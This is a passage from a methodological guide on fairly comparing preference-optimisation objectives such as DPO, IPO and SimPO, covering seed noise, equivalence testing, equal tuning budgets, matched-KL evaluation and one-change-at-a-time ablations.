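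Two runs can match for a hundred steps and still differ late in training, because some differences appear only once large margins have made the DPO gradient small.

### Step 4: Measure the noise floor

Repeating one configuration several times, before comparing it with anything, measures the noise between runs. Runs with the same seed differ only because of non-deterministic arithmetic. Runs with different seeds also differ in data order and random initial values, and their variation is the relevant noise for a claim about objectives in general.

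A handful of repeat runs gives only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value with five runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

Benchmark error bars usually describe the noise from using a limited number of test prompts. A win rate of 91% on 500 prompts, for example, has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Using more prompts reduces this error but does not show how much the score would change if someone trained the model again.

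Pairing the runs can reduce the noise. Each pair uses the same seed for both objectives, so both runs use the same data order, and the analysis uses the difference in scores within each pair. If each objective's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and are uncorrelated, the differences have a standard deviation of 2.1. With a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 1.5, and the experiment needs only half as many seeds. The correlation may be close to zero if small changes make runs diverge quickly, so it has to be estimated from trial runs.

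This step requires planning enough seeds that the standard error of the mean difference is at most about a third of the smallest difference that matters. The one-third threshold comes from equivalence testing.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. A large p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one.

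Suppose one objective beats another by an average of 2 points over three paired seeds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. A t-test gives p = 0.23, which is not significant, but this does not show that the objectives are equally good. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +5.4 points, which is too wide to conclude much about the difference.

With enough seeds, a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. An average difference of 0.3 points over 100 seeds, with a standard deviation of 1, gives p = 0.003. The difference is almost certainly real, but its 90% confidence interval is only 0.13 to 0.47. Someone who cares only about differences of a full point or more can treat the two objectives as equivalent.

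The standard way to show equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original. It reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is too large until the data show otherwise. It has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance m before seeing the results. This should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which objective to use.
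2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −m or lower.
3. Test whether they rule out a true difference of +m or higher.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, each at the 5% level.

For n paired seeds with a mean difference d and a standard deviation s, the two test statistics are

(d + m) / (s/√n) and (m − d) / (s/√n)

Both test statistics must exceed the one-sided critical value of the t-distribution, which is 1.86 for nine seeds. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −m and +m.

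If nine seeds give a mean difference of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance is 1, the test statistics are 3.9 and 2.1. Both tests succeed, and the 90% interval for the difference is −0.3 to +0.9. With a mean difference of 0.5, the second statistic would be only 1.5, and the experiment would show neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

The required number of seeds depends on the ratio of noise to tolerance. If the true difference is zero, the normal approximation for an 80% chance of success is

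n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · (s/m)² = 8.6 · (s/m)²

The first number is the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test. The second leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side, or 20% in total. With s = m = 1 point, the formula gives nine seeds. The t-test also accounts for the uncertainty from estimating the standard deviation with so few runs, so its chance of success is about 72% with nine seeds, just under 80% with ten and 85% with eleven.

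The number of seeds needed rises quickly. If the standard deviation is 2 points instead of 1, the formula gives 35 seeds. If it is 1 but the true difference is half a point, it takes about 25 seeds to show that the difference is below a full point.

Kruzhilov's eight-seed comparison of the standard and normalised losses found no significant difference, but it does not show equivalence within 1 point. If the two sets of AlpacaEval 2 scores varied independently, the 90% interval for the normalised loss's advantage would run from about −1.1 to +2.7 points, so the data would support equivalence only with a tolerance of at least 2.7 points. The algebra is much stronger evidence for equivalence in this case.

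### Step 5: Tune both objectives on equal budgets

Comparing two objectives at one fixed learning rate and one fixed β can favour one of them by accident. This problem has been documented for longer in research on optimisers. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that the choice of which settings to tune can determine which optimiser performs best.

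Choi and colleagues first repeated an earlier experiment in which Adam classified images less accurately than SGD. When they tuned only the learning rate, as the original researchers had, they got the same result. When they also tuned momentum and Adam's epsilon, all four optimisers in the comparison reached nearly the same error. In a second reproduction, Adam went from performing worse than SGD with momentum to performing better.

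With a very large epsilon and a suitable learning rate, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum, so a fully tuned Adam can never do worse than SGD with momentum. If an experiment finds that it does, the hyperparameter search was too narrow. The same reasoning applies to preference losses. cDPO with a smoothing constant of zero is DPO, so if the search includes zero and cDPO still does clearly worse than DPO, either the search or the code is at fault.

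Choi and colleagues treat Adam with a fixed epsilon and Adam with a tuned epsilon as different optimisers. The best epsilon varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. The distinction matters when two losses differ only by a constant factor, because Adam can cancel that factor exactly only if epsilon is tuned.

Later studies support the general warning:

- Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers at four model sizes. New optimisers had claimed to train 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the advantage of the best group was 1.4 times for the smallest models and 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.
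- *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports on AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training speed. Learning rate and momentum mattered most, and the best ranges of learning rates for different tasks often did not overlap. Some optimisers also lost much more than others when they had to use one setting for every task.
- *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine things to tune in an AdamW baseline. Besides the learning rate, they include warm-up, clipping, weight decay, batch size and the settings for numerical precision.

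An equal tuning budget gives each objective the same number of runs and the same rule for choosing the best one. The nominal values can differ, since a β of 0.1 has different effects in DPO, IPO and SimPO. *Backpropagated Output Momentum* (2026) uses this kind of protocol to compare a new optimiser with AdamW. In most of its language experiments, each optimiser gets ten trials to find a learning rate, with one or two seeds, and the final results use three or five seeds. On one dataset, AdamW's best rate was four times the new optimiser's, so a shared rate would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. For the largest model, both optimisers used the same preset rate without a search.

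The number of runs matters because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. If 24 configurations are equally good and the noise between seeds is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the 24 scores will on average be about 1.95 points above the true value. The highest of six would be about 1.27 points above it. An objective with four times as many trials therefore gains about 0.7 points without being any better. Rerunning each winning configuration with new seeds and reporting only those results removes this bias.

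The search should cover β and the learning rate together, because the best value of one depends on the other.

This step passes if both objectives had the same number of trials, the reruns use fresh seeds, and neither objective's best setting lies at the edge of its search range. Choi and colleagues checked the last condition for every optimiser and searched again when they had chosen the range badly.

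### Eight preference losses with tuned settings

The most thorough application of these principles to preference losses is Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, which used about 651 GPU-days. For each method they tried at least six values of β and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

They divide the methods into two groups. Pairwise losses depend on the difference between the scores of the two responses. DPO, IPO and SimPO belong to this group, as does ORPO, whose score is the log-odds log[p/(1 − p)] of a response's length-normalised probability p. Pointwise losses push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down in separate terms. This group consists of APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. (Cal-DPO is really a mixture, because its formula also contains a DPO-like term.)

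The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Method | Group | Combinations in the search | Best score | Three best configurations, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 ± 0.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 ± 1.0 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 ± 0.7 |
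| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 ± 2.3 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 ± 0.6 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 ± 0.6 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 ± 0.4 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 ± 0.6 |

Within the pairwise group, the best scores differ by only 1.4 points. The study ran each configuration once, so it can't measure how much scores vary between seeds. In Kruzhilov's experiments, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.4 points across seeds. If the noise here was similar, the differences within the group are too small to rank the objectives. ORPO's first place is especially doubtful, because its second and third configurations average only 24.4.

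The gap between the pairwise and pointwise methods was much larger, averaging 5.1 points. It also appeared on Arena-Hard, where the pairwise methods scored 19.0 to 21.5 and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks.

Other set-ups showed little difference between methods. For Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, all eight methods had length-corrected win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%. On Reddit TL;DR, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of their comparisons, and ASFT won 87%. The choice between log-odds and DPO's log-ratio had no consistent effect in any set-up.

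Tuning sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β inside the logistic function. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43 points and ORPO's by 7. DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, so the common default of 0.1 would often have been far from the best. An earlier comparison, *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), ranked KTO above DPO, IPO and CPO on most tasks. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, it used a fixed β and one model size, so its ranking may partly reflect which method suited that β. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, so their results can't settle the question.

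Gorbatovski and colleagues' budgets were also unequal. At eight billion parameters, SimPO had seven combinations and NCA had 36. This imbalance favoured the pointwise group, which still performed worse, so it can't explain the gap.

The range of learning rates searched is a more serious problem. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. Any of them might have improved outside the range, so a wider search could have narrowed or widened the gap between the two groups.

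To test the gap between the four pairwise methods and the other four, Gorbatovski and colleagues counted how many of the 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four would give a difference at least as large. On each of the four measures for the 8B model, only the actual split did, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest p-value the test can produce, and it means only that the four pairwise methods had the four highest scores. For the 3B model, the p-values were 0.014 on two measures and 0.057 and 0.44 on the other two.

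On mathematics problems, which can be scored without a judge model, the pairwise advantage was about 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 points for the 14B version. The published standard deviations over four seeds are mostly below 0.5 points, but the base model, which had no preference training, varied by a similar amount. At least part of this spread therefore comes from sampling the answers, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

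Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradients. Suppose the scaled scores are 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, so the pair is already ranked correctly. A logistic pairwise loss raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one with gradients of equal size, 0.12. ASFT raises the chosen score with a gradient of 0.05 and lowers the rejected one with a gradient of 0.73. Nearly half of ASFT's total push goes into lowering the prompt's average score, which doesn't affect the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity that the model could use for harder pairs.

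A simulation with tiny networks fits the pattern in the language models. When some prompts had higher scores for both responses, pairwise losses ranked responses more accurately than the other group of losses in networks with three hidden units. In networks with more than four, the two groups did equally well. Networks this small are only a distant analogy for language models.

The only difference that remained after tuning was therefore between losses that depend on a score difference and losses that do not. Step 1 would detect that difference, but it also separates DPO from IPO, whose tuned scores were close. Failing step 1 predicts that two losses will train differently, but it does not predict that one will produce a better model.

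### Step 6: Compare the models at matched KL

After tuning, the comparison should include at least four measurements for each objective: the mean margin on held-out pairs, the KL divergence from the reference model, the log-probability of the chosen responses and the quality of new outputs. The loss alone is not enough because KL divergence can differ several-fold between runs with different β even when their loss curves overlap.

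Losses are comparable across runs only if they are computed with the same formula and the same β. Kruzhilov evaluates all policies with −log σ(Δ), which is the DPO loss at β = 1. In one set of AdamW runs, this loss was lowest for the runs trained at β = 0 and β = 0.002, which had learned most aggressively, and highest for the run at β = 0.015. The DPO loss computed with each run's own β gave the opposite order. At β = 0 it stayed at ln 2 throughout, because the margin is multiplied by β and the loss is therefore always −log σ(0).

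A policy's quality depends on how far it has moved from the reference model, so comparing two objectives at different KLs confuses the effect of the objective with the effect of the amount of training. Suppose objective A has a win rate of 50% at a KL of 0.2 per token and 56% at 0.4, and objective B has 55% at 0.3. A's final model has the higher win rate, but interpolating between A's two results gives about 53% at a KL of 0.3, so B gains more for the same movement. Training B for longer might put it ahead.

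Gorbatovski and colleagues make this comparison by plotting win rate against KL for many values of β. For the 8B model, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates, though the confidence intervals overlapped. To estimate KL, they sampled responses from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, at a temperature of 0.9, which further favours likely tokens. An average over such samples is not exactly the KL divergence, but it can still be used to compare methods if they all use the same sampling settings.

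Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare the best tuned version from each objective, whatever their KL. Matching KL is the better test of whether the objectives produce different results when the policies move equally far from the reference model. Even at equal KL, the policies may have moved in different directions. For example, one may write longer answers rather than better ones, so experimenters should also record response length.

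The objectives are practically equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference in every chosen measure lies within that measure's tolerance. To claim that they differ, the researcher needs an interval that excludes zero, and a correction for multiple tests if they looked at several measures and would have reported a difference in any of them.

### Step 7: Change one thing at a time

If a difference remains, the last step is to find its cause. The main candidates are the optimiser, epsilon, numerical precision, length normalisation and stopping time. Changing one candidate at a time, with the seeds and data order fixed, shows whether the difference disappears.

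The strongest evidence comes from both removing and adding the suspected cause. Removing it from the run that has it should eliminate the difference, and adding it to the other run should reproduce the effect. If neither change works alone, two causes may be acting together. In Nazemi and colleagues' runs, for example, BF16 training collapsed only when the sampler also used a particular compiler. Finding such a combination takes four runs per seed, one for each on/off combination of the two causes.

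Gorbatovski and colleagues used this approach to test their explanation. They took three ways of scoring a response and put each into a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so only the form of the loss changed. The scores were ORPO's log-odds, a power of the response's per-token probability taken from a method named AlphaPO, and the ratio −βπ_ref/π. The average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent, was:

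| Score | 7B pairwise | 7B pointwise | 14B pairwise | 14B pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| −βπ_ref/π | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons, which is better evidence for the effect of the loss's form than a comparison of eight methods that differ in several ways. However, the pointwise version of AlphaPO at 14B did best with the exponent at the lowest value searched, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap between it and the pairwise version.

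Changing only one setting at a time can conflict with tuning each objective fairly. Switching from Adam to SGD at the same learning rate changes both the direction and the length of the steps, and Wen and colleagues warn against transferring settings blindly between optimisers, so each objective needs a new hyperparameter search when the optimiser changes. When only epsilon or precision changes, a first test can keep the old settings, because the aim is to see whether the gap between the objectives closes, not to find the best model.

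Checkpoints saved during a run show when a gap between the objectives appears, but a checkpoint halfway through is not the same as a complete run of half the length. The learning rate is still high at the checkpoint, whereas the shorter run would have finished with a low one. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing results at the end of training. Repeating the run at several lengths, each with its own full schedule, tests the effect of stopping time.

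Some causes take less compute to study outside language models. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) compared eight existing preference algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which software controls simulated bodies. Because the true reward is known, researchers can generate preferences, flip a chosen share of the labels and measure the trained policy's reward without a judge model. Many of the algorithms struggled with noisy labels or data of mixed quality. Researchers can run far more seeds in this setting, but it can't reproduce effects that depend on language, such as shared wording between responses.

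The step passes when one change, or one combination of changes, removes the gap on new seeds and recreates it in the other run. The table below gives a starting point for the search.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| DPO does not start at a loss of 0.693 | Policy and reference differ in weights, dropout or number format | Compute both log-probabilities with the same code in FP32 |
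| Gradients are parallel at the start but not at a later checkpoint | Different link function, β or weighting of pairs | Compare the marginal gradients pair by pair |
| SGD steps have the same direction but different lengths | A constant factor in the loss | Divide the learning rate by the same factor |
| Rescaled losses match until clipping or weight decay is switched on | Limits or penalties that were not rescaled | Rescale the clipping limit and the decay coefficient |
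| Rescaled losses differ under Adam, mainly in early steps or at a tiny β | Adam's epsilon | Multiply epsilon by the same factor as the loss |
| Gradients look normal but few of the stored weights change | Updates lost to rounding | Repeat with FP32 weights and calculations |
| The gap depends on response length | Summed against averaged log-probabilities | Train on pairs of equal length with β rescaled |
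| Losses agree but KL divergence differs | Different β with a similar βΔ | Evaluate both policies with one β |
| Margins agree but the chosen responses' probabilities differ | Likelihood displacement | Track both log-probabilities and add a loss term for the chosen response |
| The gap shrinks or reverses in longer runs | Different training speed | Repeat at several lengths and compare at equal KL |
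| The gap disappears when both objectives have more trials | Unequal tuning | Rerun both winners with new seeds |
| The gap changes sign between seeds | Random variation | Add paired seeds and apply the two one-sided tests |
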